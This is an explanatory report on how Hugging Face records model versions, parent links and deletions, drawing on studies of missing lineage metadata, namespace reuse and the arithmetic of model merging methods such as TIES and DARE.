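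Python developers can tolerate these gaps because they usually reuse a library by listing it as a requirement, as the weather program does. When they copy code instead, the copy often remains recognizable, so a search for a few distinctive lines may find it.

Models are usually reused by copying and altering them. B's fine-tune relates to A's checkpoint as quickcharts relates to the chart library, but it has no distinctive lines to search for. A model registry that adopted all of PyPI's rules would keep both files unchanged for as long as they stayed up, and could show which account or workflow had published each. It still wouldn't connect them unless B named A's checkpoint as the parent.

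## How Hugging Face records a model's versions and parents

Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. These repositories use Git, which programmers use to track source code (Hugging Face, *Create and manage a repository*). A repository's ID combines an account name with a model name, as in `mistralai/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3`.

By convention, a Hugging Face repository holds one checkpoint, so it is closer to a single PyPI release than to a whole project. Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions* recommends that someone who trains the same model on different data upload the result to a new repository and link the two with a shared tag, a "Collection" that groups related repositories, or a mention in the description. For instance, one model that generates anime backgrounds lists its siblings under the heading "Other pre-trained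 model versions". This list helps a person browsing the page, but a program couldn't tell from it which checkpoint came first or whether one was derived from another.

### Commits, branches and tags

Whenever someone changes a repository, Git saves a commit, which is a snapshot of all the files with a date, a message and a reference to the previous commit. Each commit has a 40-character hash. Weight files are too large for Git to handle well, so Hugging Face stores them separately, and Git keeps a small pointer file with the SHA-256 hash and size of the actual weight file.

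Hugging Face's guide to storage limits includes an example of a weights file that was replaced under the same name. Somebody added `model.safetensors` to a repository in November 2022, and in April 2024 it was replaced by a file of the same size (440,449,768 bytes) but with a different hash. The commit message indicates that the update only renamed some of the model's internal parts, so the model probably behaved as before. Git would also have accepted entirely different weights, while PyPI would have refused the second file regardless of what had changed.

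Git also lets owners name particular states of a repository. A branch is a name that moves forward with each new commit, and the default branch is called "main". A tag labels one commit, for example to mark a release. The dataset repository `bigcode/the-stack` has two branches, main and v1.1.a1, and one tag, v1.0, which all point to different commits.

A user can download files by branch, tag or commit hash. A branch gives them its newest version. A tag is more stable, but an owner can delete it and recreate it on a different commit. Only the commit hash pins the contents, and Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* notes that users must give the full hash rather than the common seven-character form. Someone who pins a commit gets either the same contents or an error, which is about the same assurance as requesting a particular file from PyPI.

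### Renaming, squashing and deleting

Owners can rename a repository or transfer it, for example from a personal account to an organization. This changes the model's ID, so the account in the current ID may not be the one that first published the model. A reply in the forum thread *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded to my organization?* says that Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, which keeps old links working. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* doesn't mention redirects or explain what happens if another model later takes the old name.

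An owner can also make a public repository private, which, unlike deletion, is reversible. Anyone else who follows a link to it then sees "404 - Repo not found" and might think the owner had deleted it.

Hugging Face offers a function that squashes all of a repository's commits into one, because repositories with more than a few thousand commits become slow to use. Squashing keeps the current files but permanently removes the history, including old versions of large files, which frees storage space. The history of *test-squash*, a demonstration repository by Hugging Face staff member meganariley, consists of one commit, and all three files have the message "Super-squash branch 'main' using huggingface_hub". A visitor can see that a squash took place, but not how many commits it replaced or what was in them.

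Some old files can survive a squash. Hugging Face stores the commits from a pull request (a proposed change to a repository) separately from the main branch. According to the storage guide, large files may remain in those commits after the owner squashes the main branch. An investigator might find an old checkpoint there, unless the owner has deleted those commits too.

A reply in the forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* describes squashing as a tool for "power users" and says repositories are meant to keep their history. It also suggests that people who don't need their old checkpoints could store them in a temporary repository and delete it once the final checkpoints are ready. Deleting the repository saves space, but anyone who has already fine-tuned one of the temporary checkpoints loses the evidence of what they started from.

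If an owner deletes only a weights file, nobody can download it, but Git still has the pointer with its hash and size unless the owner also rewrites the history. An investigator who obtains a copy elsewhere can check it against that hash. Deleting the whole repository also removes the pointers, and Hugging Face describes this as irreversible. Cards in other repositories may still name the deleted model, since deleting a parent doesn't edit its children's files.

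### The fields for parents and successors

The model card is the repository's `README.md` file, which starts with a block of machine-readable fields. If an uploader adds or changes a parent there, the edit appears in the commit history until someone squashes that history. Uploaders don't have to provide a card, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*.

The "base_model" field accepts one repository ID or a list of them. A second field, "base_model_relation", records how the model was derived: "finetune", "adapter", "quantized" or "merge". If the uploader leaves it out, Hugging Face infers the relation, though its guide to model cards doesn't explain how. Readers can tell whether the uploader stated the relation or the platform inferred it by checking the card's source for the field.

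The four types don't cover every way of making one model from another. Chen and colleagues give the example of `mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B`, a copy of `Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B` in a different file format. Hugging Face has no relation type for a change of format and lists the copy as a fine-tune. Someone checking which descendants had received further training would examine it unnecessarily. Some uploaders may also be inventing their own types, since a dataset published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) contains 11 different values for the relation.

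The "new_version" field goes in the older model's card, so the owner has to return to that card after releasing the successor. Hugging Face staff sometimes prompt owners to do this. For example, in the September 2024 proposal *Expose metadata link to next version of the model*, davanstrien suggested linking an older Mistral model to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and the change was accepted. If the newer model's card names its own successor, the older model's page links directly to the latest version.

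The owner of the older model controls this field, so the maker of a hostile fork can't use it to declare the original obsolete, which they could do with PyPI's Obsoletes-Dist. The parent field, however, is in the child's card, so anyone can name lab A's model as their model's parent, even if A disagrees or the claim is false. Hugging Face's software checks a card's metadata on upload, but the guides describe no test of whether the model came from the parent it names.

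Other users can suggest corrections. julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, proposed a parent link for a quantized copy of a Meta model that another user, bartowski, had uploaded. Bartowski made the change by hand and promised to include the field in future. Owners can also ignore such suggestions, or turn off pull requests and discussions for the repository.

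### B's card and its place in the model tree

In the example of the faulty checkpoint, company B fine-tuned lab A's model for customer service. Suppose A's repository is `lab-a/base-7b` and B's is `company-b/support-7b`. B's card could begin like this:

```yaml
---
language: en
license: other
base_model: lab-a/base-7b
base_model_relation: finetune
---
```

From such fields, Hugging Face builds what it calls a model tree. B's page shows A's model as its base, and someone who starts from A's page can look up the models derived from it. If C and E also publish their models and fill in their cards, the branch looks like this:

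```text
lab-a/base-7b
└── company-b/support-7b            (finetune)
    └── hobbyist-c/blend-7b         (merge, also from d/chat-7b)
        └── firm-e/blend-7b-8bit    (quantized)
```

The first link depends entirely on the `base_model` line. Without it, B's fine-tune and everything below it would disappear from under A's model, even if C's and E's cards were accurate. E's model appears only if E uploads it to a public repository. A firm that quantizes a model and puts it straight into a product creates no card.

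Programs can read the same links. Hugging Face tags each fine-tune with `base_model:finetune:` followed by the parent's ID, as Laufer and colleagues describe. Lab A could search for the tag with its own ID to get a list that includes B, then search with B's ID to find fine-tunes of B. It could find merges and quantized copies by searching for the tags for those relations.

In May 2026, Hugging Face added a "Base only" switch to its list of models. According to *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026), the switch hides all fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies, "leaving just the original base models". It presumably relies on declared parents, so a fine-tune without one would stay in the list and look like an original.

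### Naming a repository and naming a checkpoint

B's card names A's repository but not the file B started from, which can matter if the repository has held more than one set of weights. Suppose A uploads its checkpoint on 3 March and B downloads it a week later. On 2 April, A replaces the weights with a corrected file under the same name. B publishes its fine-tune on 20 April with the card shown above. In September, a researcher finds the security hole in the March file.

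Anyone who follows the link from B's card and downloads A's model now gets the April file. They could test it, find no fault and wrongly conclude that B's model is safe. Another company that fine-tuned the April file would have the same line in its card, so a warning to everyone who named `lab-a/base-7b` would alarm that company needlessly.

The commit history helps only a little. It shows that A's repository held two different weights files before B published, but B's card doesn't include a download date. If A has squashed its repository, the history may not show even that. Dates are even less useful for the oldest models, because Hugging Face began recording repository creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every earlier repository that date.

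The documented fields for a model card provide no way to specify the exact checkpoint a model was trained from. Hugging Face's *Repository Cards*, which lists the fields that its Python software supports, states that the value of "base_model" "must be the ID of a model on the Hub" or a list of such IDs. It lists no accompanying field for a branch, commit or file hash. By contrast, evaluation results have a field called "dataset_revision" for the exact commit of the dataset used in a test.

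The "parent_commit" option refers to the previous commit in the same repository, not to the model from which this one was derived. It stops two people from accidentally overwriting each other's edits.

B could still record the parent's hash in the card, either in an extra field, which the software accepts, or in the description. The SHA-256 hash of the weights file would be the best choice. A commit hash also identifies the weights, but it changes even when someone only corrects a spelling mistake in the card, so many commits can contain the same checkpoint. An investigator could use either hash, but Hugging Face gives neither a defined role in the model tree, so A couldn't rely on an ordinary search to find everyone who had started from the March file.

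If Lab A gave each checkpoint its own repository and never replaced the weights, the repository's name would be enough to identify the checkpoint. Hugging Face's convention of one checkpoint per repository comes close to this, but B can't control whether A follows it.

### PyPI and Hugging Face side by side

| | PyPI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the entry | A project with all its releases | A repository, by convention with one checkpoint |
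| Order of versions | Version numbers | Commits within a repository, and an optional link from an older model to a newer one |
| Can a file change under the same name? | No | Yes, but a commit hash pins its contents |
| Versions for different platforms or precisions | Usually wheels in the same release | Often separate repositories, which may have different owners |
| Parent field | None | `base_model`, which names one or more repositories |
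| Who checks the parent? | Nobody, as there is no field | Software checks the card's metadata, but the guides describe no check of the claim itself |
| What remains after deletion | The ban on reusing file names, and often a stored copy of the file | The hash and size of a deleted weights file; after deletion of a repository, mentions in other models' cards |

PyPI groups a package's builds under one version where it can, but Hugging Face advises people to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link it to the original through the parent field. This lets someone other than the original developer provide a smaller copy, but a warning on the original page doesn't automatically appear beside the copy.

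### One model, thousands of repositories

On 25 June 2025, Chen and colleagues counted 13,725 models in the family of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They based the count on the parents declared in model cards. Fine-tuning, including adapters, made up about 51% of the recorded operations, quantization 41% and merging 7%.

Only people with write access to Meta's account can publish under the name `meta-llama`, so anyone else who fine-tunes or quantizes Llama has to publish the result under their own account. A company that fine-tunes Llama and a volunteer who then shrinks the fine-tune to fit on a laptop will normally have separate repositories, with separate cards and histories. The storage guide mentions people who upload "hundreds of automated quants", so a single account may hold quantized copies of many developers' models.

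The family also grew from 10,919 members on 12 March 2025 to 13,875 on 2 July, an average of about 185 a week. If Meta had found a fault in March and listed the descendants then, that list would have been missing thousands of models by July.

Laufer and colleagues found 146 models derived from IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Only 18 of them, five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies, came directly from the base model. A search for cards that name the base model as a parent would find those 18 and miss the other 128, which name one of its descendants instead.

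Even after finding them all, IBM could only leave a warning on each page, except where the owner had turned off discussions. It couldn't edit the cards or add a corrected file to somebody else's repository.

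## How much declared lineage is missing, wrong or lost

On 25 June 2025, Hugging Face had 1,817,398 public models, and 540,838 of them, about 30%, declared a parent. Chen and colleagues counted these from the card metadata of every public model on the site. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) also estimates that fewer than 30% of models name a parent.

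Some of the other models have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch. Others have a parent that their makers didn't record. Telling them apart requires investigating each model individually, which Chen and colleagues did for a sample.

### A hand check of 378 models

The researchers sampled 378 of the 24,686 models that made up the most-downloaded 10% of Hugging Face's text-generation models. Two of them independently investigated each model's origins, using developers' websites, code repositories and their own knowledge of the field, and a third settled disagreements. The two rarely disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.921, where 1 is perfect agreement.

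| What the card declares | What the researchers found | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A parent | The declaration is correct | 172 |
| A parent | The declaration is wrong | 5 |
| No parent | The model has a parent | 79 |
| No parent | No parent found | 122 |

Of the 177 declarations, 172 are correct, a precision of 97.2%. Chen and colleagues count 172 + 79 = 251 derived models, of which 172 correctly declare their parent, a recall of 68.5%.

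A reader can therefore usually trust a parent link, but can't conclude much from its absence. Of the 201 sampled models that declared no parent, 39% had one. If Hugging Face's "Base only" switch relies on declared parents, it would include those derived models.

Both percentages are approximate. The total of 251 leaves out the five models with wrong declarations, and if those also have parents, recall drops to 67.2%. Sampling error matters more, because the sample contains about 250 derived models. Recall across all 24,686 popular models could plausibly be between 63% and 74%.

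All five wrong declarations were on models labeled as fine-tunes. Chen and colleagues mention elsewhere that 41 models in the sample had that label. If the five are among those 41, about one fine-tune label in eight was wrong, and the overall precision of 97.2% overstates the label's reliability.

Some makers overlook the parent field. Google's gemma-2b-it, for example, has no link to the model that Google fine-tuned to make it. Even with a correct link, a record may omit most of how the model was made. Only 11 of the 41 fine-tunes named a training dataset, so a reader of the other 30 cards might learn which model the maker started with but not what data they trained it on.

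### Popular models and the rest of the hub

Recall is probably lower than 68.5% across the rest of Hugging Face, because popular models have more users who might notice a missing parent and suggest adding it. Popular models' cards also seem to be better in other ways. In Chen's sample, 28% of the cards had no licence, whereas *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the licence fields were empty in a much larger set of 317,133 language models.

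The hand check could also miss parents, so the sample may contain more than 79 undeclared parents. The researchers relied largely on published documentation and would probably have counted a model as an original if its maker had never mentioned a parent.

Obscure models might have better records because some training software writes the model card automatically, so no one has to remember to fill in each field. Laufer and colleagues found phrases such as "automatically generated" in the cards of about 30% of derived models. Nobody has measured whether these cards identify parent models more accurately than cards written by people.

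If the sample's figures held for the whole site, Hugging Face would have had about 770,000 derived models in June 2025, about 240,000 of them with no correct parent on record. This is a rough guess based on 378 popular text models.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), an older study, covered far more models but examined them less closely. It tried to analyse the cards of over 800,000 models, but at least 36% had no card. It used a language model, Llama 3, to read the rest, and about 35% of those cards contained nothing useful about their models. That left about 330,000 models, or 40% of the total, with informative cards.

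Many of these informative cards named the model at the root of the family instead of the immediate parent. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000 named the immediate parent. That would be at most a fifth of all models, but this share isn't comparable with Chen's recall because the total includes models that have no parent.

Naming only the root checkpoint is a particularly awkward error because the information is true but incomplete. In the example of the faulty checkpoint, B fine-tuned lab A's checkpoint, hobbyist C merged B's model with one by D, and firm E quantized the merge. If E's card named only A's checkpoint, A could find E's model more easily than by following the full chain. But the card would omit D's model, so a warning about that model would not reach E.

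A model without a card can't declare a parent in the usual field, and estimates of how many models lack one differ widely. Laufer and colleagues found that 33% of 1.86 million models had no card. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues put the share at over 50% in one place and over 60% in another. Laufer and colleagues also report that models in family trees almost always have a card. This is partly because they built the trees from parent links that uploaders normally enter in the card.

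Cards also get shorter as models get further from the original, so people using the models furthest down a chain, who most need to know what happened earlier, tend to get the least documentation. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters.

### Missing links add up

If uploaders record each link independently with probability 0.685, the chance that all three links between A's checkpoint and E's product are on record is 32%, well below the 73% in the earlier example. For a chain of six links, the chance is about 10% (0.685 to the power 6). Six is the average length of the chains that Chen and colleagues could trace, which include only chains whose links someone recorded.

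A lab that searches for descendants of its own model misses all those below the first gap in the chain. In a six-link chain with these odds, it would find about two of the six descendants on average.

Real links aren't independent, because one developer may make several models in a row and fill in the field for all of them or for none. In the extreme case, if all six links were always present or absent together, the chain would be complete 68.5% of the time. The true figure for a six-link chain is probably between 10% and 68.5%, but nobody has measured it.

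### Labels that don't fit

Some errors occur because Hugging Face's form has no relation type for a change of file format, as with the converted copy of Qwen3-0.6B. Chen and colleagues give another example, `Qdrant/bge-small-en-v1.5-onnx-Q`. Its maker converted a BAAI model to ONNX, a format for running models in different software, and quantized it. The "quantized" label would describe only the second step, and no label exists for the conversion.

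Ajibode and colleagues distinguish seven ways of making one model from another, including distillation and pruning (removing the less important parts of a network to make it smaller). Someone who prunes a model and wants to fill in the relation on its card has to choose a type that doesn't fit.

A wrong label matters when a parent model turns out to have a fault. A converted copy should behave almost exactly like the original, so investigators can assume it has the fault too, but they would have to test a fine-tune.

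A card can also name the right parent but give the wrong licence. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parents and children across 320,065 links and found that they differed in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which prohibits those uses or requires a copy of Google's agreement.

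A company can release a fine-tune of its own model under looser terms than the original, so not every licence change is a violation. But someone outside Google who fine-tunes Gemma can't remove Google's conditions by entering "mit" in the licence field.

### Recovering parents from other evidence

People who leave the parent field blank sometimes mention the parent elsewhere on the card. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, tested how much these mentions help identify the parent, using HuggingBench, a collection of Hugging Face data from December 2024. One of its tasks is to identify the parents of 2,055 derived models, nearly all of them fine-tunes. HuggingBench excludes the block of fields at the top of each card, including the parent field.

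Podstawski wrote a simple program that lists every model ID in the remaining text in order of appearance. The list included the correct parent for 54.3% of the models, almost always as the first entry. Podstawski then combined this program with a method that predicts missing links from the pattern of known ones. Each model scores 1 if the correct parent is the first guess, one half if it is the second, one third if it is the third, and so on. Either method alone averaged about 0.55, and the two together averaged 0.83.

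The program would probably do worse on models with undeclared parents. HuggingBench can only test it on models whose parents are on record, so most of their makers had presumably filled in the field. Someone who leaves it blank may not write much in the description either. For the other 46% of models, the program couldn't find the parent's ID anywhere on the card outside that field.

Configuration files are another source of clues. Most language models come with one, which describes the model's basic structure to the software that loads it. Ajibode and colleagues found that these files change in typical ways when someone modifies a model. For instance, derived models often drop general text-generation settings, and quantized ones gain quantization settings. The researchers trained programs to guess missing licences and relation types from these patterns and a repository's tags.

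Filling the gaps this way let them follow how each model was made in 131,788 chains, up from 31,795, and trace 131,356 licence chains, up from 60,965. Incompatible licences appeared in 34.8% of the licence patterns before and 36.8% afterwards, so the hidden part of the record seems to have much the same licensing problems as the visible part.

The method labels links that already exist and doesn't find a parent that nobody has declared. A predicted licence is also less useful than a predicted relation type. The relation type depends on how the model was made, whether or not its maker declares it, but only the rights holder can decide the licence terms, so a user can't rely on a prediction of them.

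Configuration files may contain more direct evidence that the method doesn't use. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file of a chatbot called `bigjoedata/rockchatbot`, which contains the name `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`, probably the model its maker started from. The programs miss this because they use only the names of the settings, not their values.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues assumed that models in the same family resemble each other, so they filled each missing field with the most common value among the model's relatives. This gave the right relation type 80% of the time, compared with 61% when they used the most common value overall. That is accurate enough for deciding which of thousands of models to examine first, but not for telling a company that its product contains a faulty parent model.

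They also considered whether Hugging Face could require better documentation. They think this is "doomed to fail", and compare it to documenting software, which everyone recommends and few people do. A new rule also wouldn't help with the millions of models already online. Their point about existing models is hard to dispute, but they may be too pessimistic about the parent field. Naming a parent takes one line, and in Chen's sample the people who did so were nearly always right.

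Hugging Face's metadata often doesn't record which model another came from. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) hired trained annotators to fill in this and other missing details for 2,875 of the most downloaded models.

### Parents that disappear

Correct records can also be lost later. Chen and colleagues compared 17 weekly lists of Hugging Face's public models, from 12 March to 2 July 2025. In an average week, 27,311 models appeared and 6,190 disappeared. Most of those that disappeared had no recorded parent or child, but 127 were base models for others. Their removal affected 299 models directly and left 528 models further down the lineage untraceable.

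At that rate, more than 27,000 models a year could no longer be traced to their origins. The true number of deletions may be somewhat lower than the study suggests, because it relies on comparing lists of public models, and a model's name also disappears from these lists when its owner renames the repository or makes it private.

When a model is deleted, its children's cards still name it, but its own card disappears, along with any links to its own parents. If C deleted the merge, E's card would still name `hobbyist-c/blend-7b`, but nobody could look up that C made it from B's and D's models.

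Chen and colleagues recommend that developers keep their own copies of important base models where the licence allows. This keeps the weights available, but uploaded copies can create new confusion about which model is which, as happened with Stable Diffusion.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator from 2022. Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). It was very popular on Hugging Face. A page saved before its removal, *Update README.md* (2023), shows 10,700 likes and 204 discussion entries.

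The repository disappeared in August 2024. According to the card of one later copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, Runway took the page down. An IEEE Spectrum article looked at whether the removal was related to child sexual abuse material. It says that people had used this model in particular to produce such images, and that the model may have been trained on real ones.

Users of derived models learned about the removal from each other. muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, warned on one such model's page that the original was gone and advised people to use something else. In 2025, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, was still trying to download the original from the old address and asked for access, thinking the problem was with accepting the licence. Another user replied that the repository no longer existed and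 suggested a copy "with the same content".

That copy belongs to an account called `stable-diffusion-v1-5`. Its page, *SD v1.5 community*, describes its contents as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models" and shows 2.36 million downloads for the main model. Other people uploaded their own copies. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* for one of these says that the copy is a mirror with no connection to Runway, and that changes to the original card are marked in red or green.

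These uploaders were open about what they were doing, and their copies may well be exact. But a new user can't check the copies against the original repository, because its file hashes disappeared with it. The user would need an old copy of the weights or a hash recorded before August 2024.

The recorded lineage of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also now split across several repositories. Model cards for fine-tunes made before the removal list Runway's repository as the parent, unless the owners have since edited the cards. Cards for newer fine-tunes may list any of the copies. Finding every descendant therefore requires knowing every address the model has had, even though the weights may be the same at each one.

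The copies also distort measurements of which models people use. Longpre and colleagues ranked models by downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, including only models created in that period to focus on current use. The repository stable-diffusion-v1-5 came second, with 2.4% of downloads, and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive came fifth, with 1.1%. Both are re-uploads of a 2022 model and were included because the repositories were new.

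The removal did little to stop people using the model, if that was its aim. It also removed the only page where Runway could have posted a warning that everyone would recognize as official.

### Weights that change without notice

A parent model can be hard to identify even if it is still online, because its owner may have changed it. Chen and colleagues looked for substantive changes after a repository's first upload by setting aside documentation edits and searching the titles of the other commits for words such as "update", "checkpoint" and "fix". They found such changes in 145,445 models, or 8.0% of the total.

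Base models changed much more often than average. The 145,445 changed models included 13,666 of the site's 49,648 base models, more than a quarter. The name in the parent field of many derived models could therefore refer to more than one state of the parent.

Commit titles are only a rough guide, because the search would count a small correction to a settings file and miss new weights uploaded under a title like "add files". The 8.0% figure therefore measures how often people change a published model, and the share who replace the weights could be lower or higher.

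Over the same period, only 1,899 repositories, or 0.1%, used the field that links to a newer version. The field doesn't help an owner who replaces a file in the same repository, so leaving it blank after changing a model isn't always an oversight. When a file is replaced this way, users have to read the commit history to find out that anything has changed.

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models. It found that in 40.87% of cases where an owner changed the weights, neither the version in the model's name nor the documentation reflected the change.

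Model names were generally an unreliable guide to lineage. The researchers counted 148 different naming patterns, and only 17% of the derived models had names that included a word for how they were made. One person had uploaded two models with the same base model and nearly identical settings, but nobody could guess the relationship from their names, `test_classifier` and `emotion_text_classifier`.

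Version numbers were also a poor guide to what had changed. In software, a step from 1.0 to 2.0 usually signals bigger changes than a step from 1.0 to 1.1. Models with major version numbers had more changes on average, 31 compared with 10. But when the researchers sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no significant difference between major and minor versions, and concluded that people often choose the numbers arbitrarily. If a parent model goes from 1.1 to 2.0, users can't tell from the number whether the weights, the training data or only the settings have changed.

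### Names that pass to someone else

A deleted model's name can also come to refer to a different model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, other users can take its name. The new owner could then publish a model under the same full ID as one that people already use.

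Moving a model to another account doesn't fully prevent this. Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, but if someone else takes over the old name and publishes a model there, the old address leads to their model instead. Users might not notice, because the address they use would still work.

The main danger is that the replacement could be malicious. Some model files can run code on the machine that loads them, so the harm could extend well beyond bad answers. Saraf and Balassiano found model names that someone else could take over in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face, and in thousands of open-source projects. They demonstrated the problem on both services without intending harm and reported it to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

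A reused model ID is worse for lineage records than an empty parent field, which at least shows that something is missing. Suppose lab B built a model from lab A's `lab-a/base-7b`, then lab A closed its account and a stranger published a different model under the same ID. B's card would still name that ID, and the link would still work. A researcher who followed it would test a model that B had never used, and would have no obvious reason to suspect a mistake.

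People who download a model by its full commit hash are protected, because the request fails if the new repository doesn't contain that commit, but the parent field has no such safeguard.

Google received the report in February 2025 and responded by scanning daily for models whose original account no longer exists. Customers can't deploy those models through Vertex AI, but the scan doesn't correct the Hugging Face model cards that list them as parents.

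## Why merges and chains of fine-tunes do not fit version numbers

Even if every uploader filled in the parent field correctly and nobody renamed or deleted a repository, it would still be hard to number models the way Django numbers its releases. One team decides what goes into Django 3.0.12 and what comes after it. When two strangers fine-tune the same model, no one is in charge of putting their versions in order, and the order wouldn't mean much.

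### The family of A's checkpoint

Because a merge joins branches together, a family of models forms a graph (a network of points and arrows) rather than a simple tree. If D's model also started from A's checkpoint, the graph looks like this:

```text
               lab-a/base-7b
                /         \
         fine-tune       fine-tune
              /             \
company-b/support-7b     d/chat-7b
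              \             /
               \   merge   /
            hobbyist-c/blend-7b
                     |
                 quantized
                     |
           firm-e/blend-7b-8bit
```

Some of these models have a clear order. A's checkpoint came before B's fine-tune, which came before C's merge. B's and D's models have no such order, since neither replaces or builds on the other. The same is true of a further fine-tune of B's model and a further fine-tune of D's. Someone could number the five models so that every parent had a lower number than its children, but either B's or D's could be number 2, and readers would probably assume that number 3 improved on number 2.

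Git also has merges, and a merge commit stores the hashes of both parent commits. Hugging Face's parent field can also list several parents, but it identifies them by name.

Version numbers can mislead even when one account publishes all the versions. PJMixers-Archive has uploaded a series of merges called LLaMa-3-CursedStock. In Chen and colleagues' data, version 1.6 has 52 declared parents, version 1.8 has 34 and version 2.0 has 47, so at least 18 parents were dropped between 1.6 and 1.8, and at least 13 were added between 1.8 and 2.0. A flaw in Django usually stays in each new release until somebody fixes it, but a faulty parent of CursedStock 1.6 could be absent from 1.8 and back in 2.0 without anyone having fixed or noticed the fault.

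### The arithmetic of a merge

Many merges come from mergekit, a free tool from the company Arcee. It loads the parent models, matches their blocks of weights by name and applies a formula to them, as *LLMTailor* (2026) describes. Merging two seven-billion-weight models takes about ten minutes without a GPU, according to Hugging Face's tutorial *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit* (2024).

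The simplest formula is a weighted average. For two parents with weights W₁ and W₂, it is

W = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂, where α₁ + α₂ = 1.

Merging generally requires parents that have the same structure and started from the same weights, according to *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024). Methods for merging independently trained models existed but were much less successful at the time. The parents of a merge therefore usually share an ancestor, which makes the diamond shape in the graph above normal. If C's merge of B's and D's models works well, that alone is a hint that D also started from A's checkpoint.

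Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning made:

W = B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B)

Here B is the base model's weight (not company B), Wᵢ is the corresponding weight in the i-th fine-tune, and λᵢ sets how much of that fine-tune's change to add. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that this is also a weighted average in which the base model's share is 1 − Σλᵢ. That share is zero if the λ values add up to 1.

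The following example merges B's and D's fine-tunes of A's checkpoint, using four weights, the first of which is from the earlier example. The changes are larger than fine-tuning would normally make, to make them easy to see.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's checkpoint (base) | 0.210 | −0.500 | 0.080 | 0.300 |
| B's fine-tune | 0.204 | −0.460 | 0.110 | 0.290 |
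| D's fine-tune | 0.390 | −0.570 | 0.140 | 0.310 |
| Task arithmetic, both λ = 0.5 | 0.297 | −0.515 | 0.125 | 0.300 |
| TIES, keeping half the changes | 0.390 | −0.570 | 0.110 | 0.300 |
| DARE, one possible draw | 0.384 | −0.500 | 0.110 | 0.310 |

For the first weight, task arithmetic gives 0.210 + 0.5 × (−0.006) + 0.5 × 0.180 = 0.297, which is the average of B's and D's weights. With λ = 0.4 for each, a fifth of A's weight would remain and the result would be 0.280.

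TIES is meant to stop the parents' changes from interfering with each other. It first discards each parent's smallest changes. In the example, B's changes to weights 2 and 3 survive, as do D's changes to weights 1 and 2. B and D changed weight 2 in opposite directions, B by +0.040 and D by −0.070. TIES keeps the direction with the larger total, so it uses only D's change. In the merged model, the first two weights equal D's, the third equals B's and the fourth equals A's.

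DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps half the changes, it doubles each one it keeps. The draw in the table kept B's changes to weights 1 and 3 and D's changes to weights 1 and 4, and another draw would give different numbers. Mergekit's "dare_ties" method combines DARE with the TIES rule for resolving disagreements.

Slerp (spherical linear interpolation) combines two models by treating a whole block of weights as an arrow in a high-dimensional space. Averaging two equally long arrows that point in different directions gives a shorter arrow, whereas slerp rotates one toward the other and preserves the length. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the parents of a merge usually point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99 or more (1 means exactly the same direction). At 0.99, the average is only about 0.25% shorter, so slerp and plain averaging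 give nearly the same result.

Another method, passthrough, stacks layers (a network's successive processing stages) from different models without mixing their weights. In the tutorial's example, the last eight layers of one 32-layer model go on top of all 32 layers of another, which turns two seven-billion-weight models into one with nine billion. The resulting model has two parents, although each of its layers comes from only one of them.

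### What someone needs to repeat a merge

A merge is a fixed calculation on existing files, so anyone with a complete enough record could rerun it and compare the hash of the result. The record must include the exact checkpoint of every parent and of the base, the method and its settings, the mixing weights for each layer and, for methods that use randomness, such as DARE, the random seed.

Mergekit reads these instructions from a short text file, and makers often publish it. One example is the recipe for a model that mlabonne (2024), in *Monarch-7B*, merged from three others:

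| What a repeatable record needs | What the Monarch-7B recipe contains |
|---|---|
| Parents | OmniTruthyBeagle-7B-v0, NeuBeagle-7B and NeuralOmniBeagle-7B |
| Base model | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
| Exact checkpoints | Repository names only, with no commits or hashes |
| Method | DARE combined with TIES |
| Mixing weights | 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the same in every layer |
| Share of changes kept | 65%, 60% and 60% |
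| Number format | bfloat16, a 16-bit format |
| Random seed | 0 |
| Version of mergekit | Not given |

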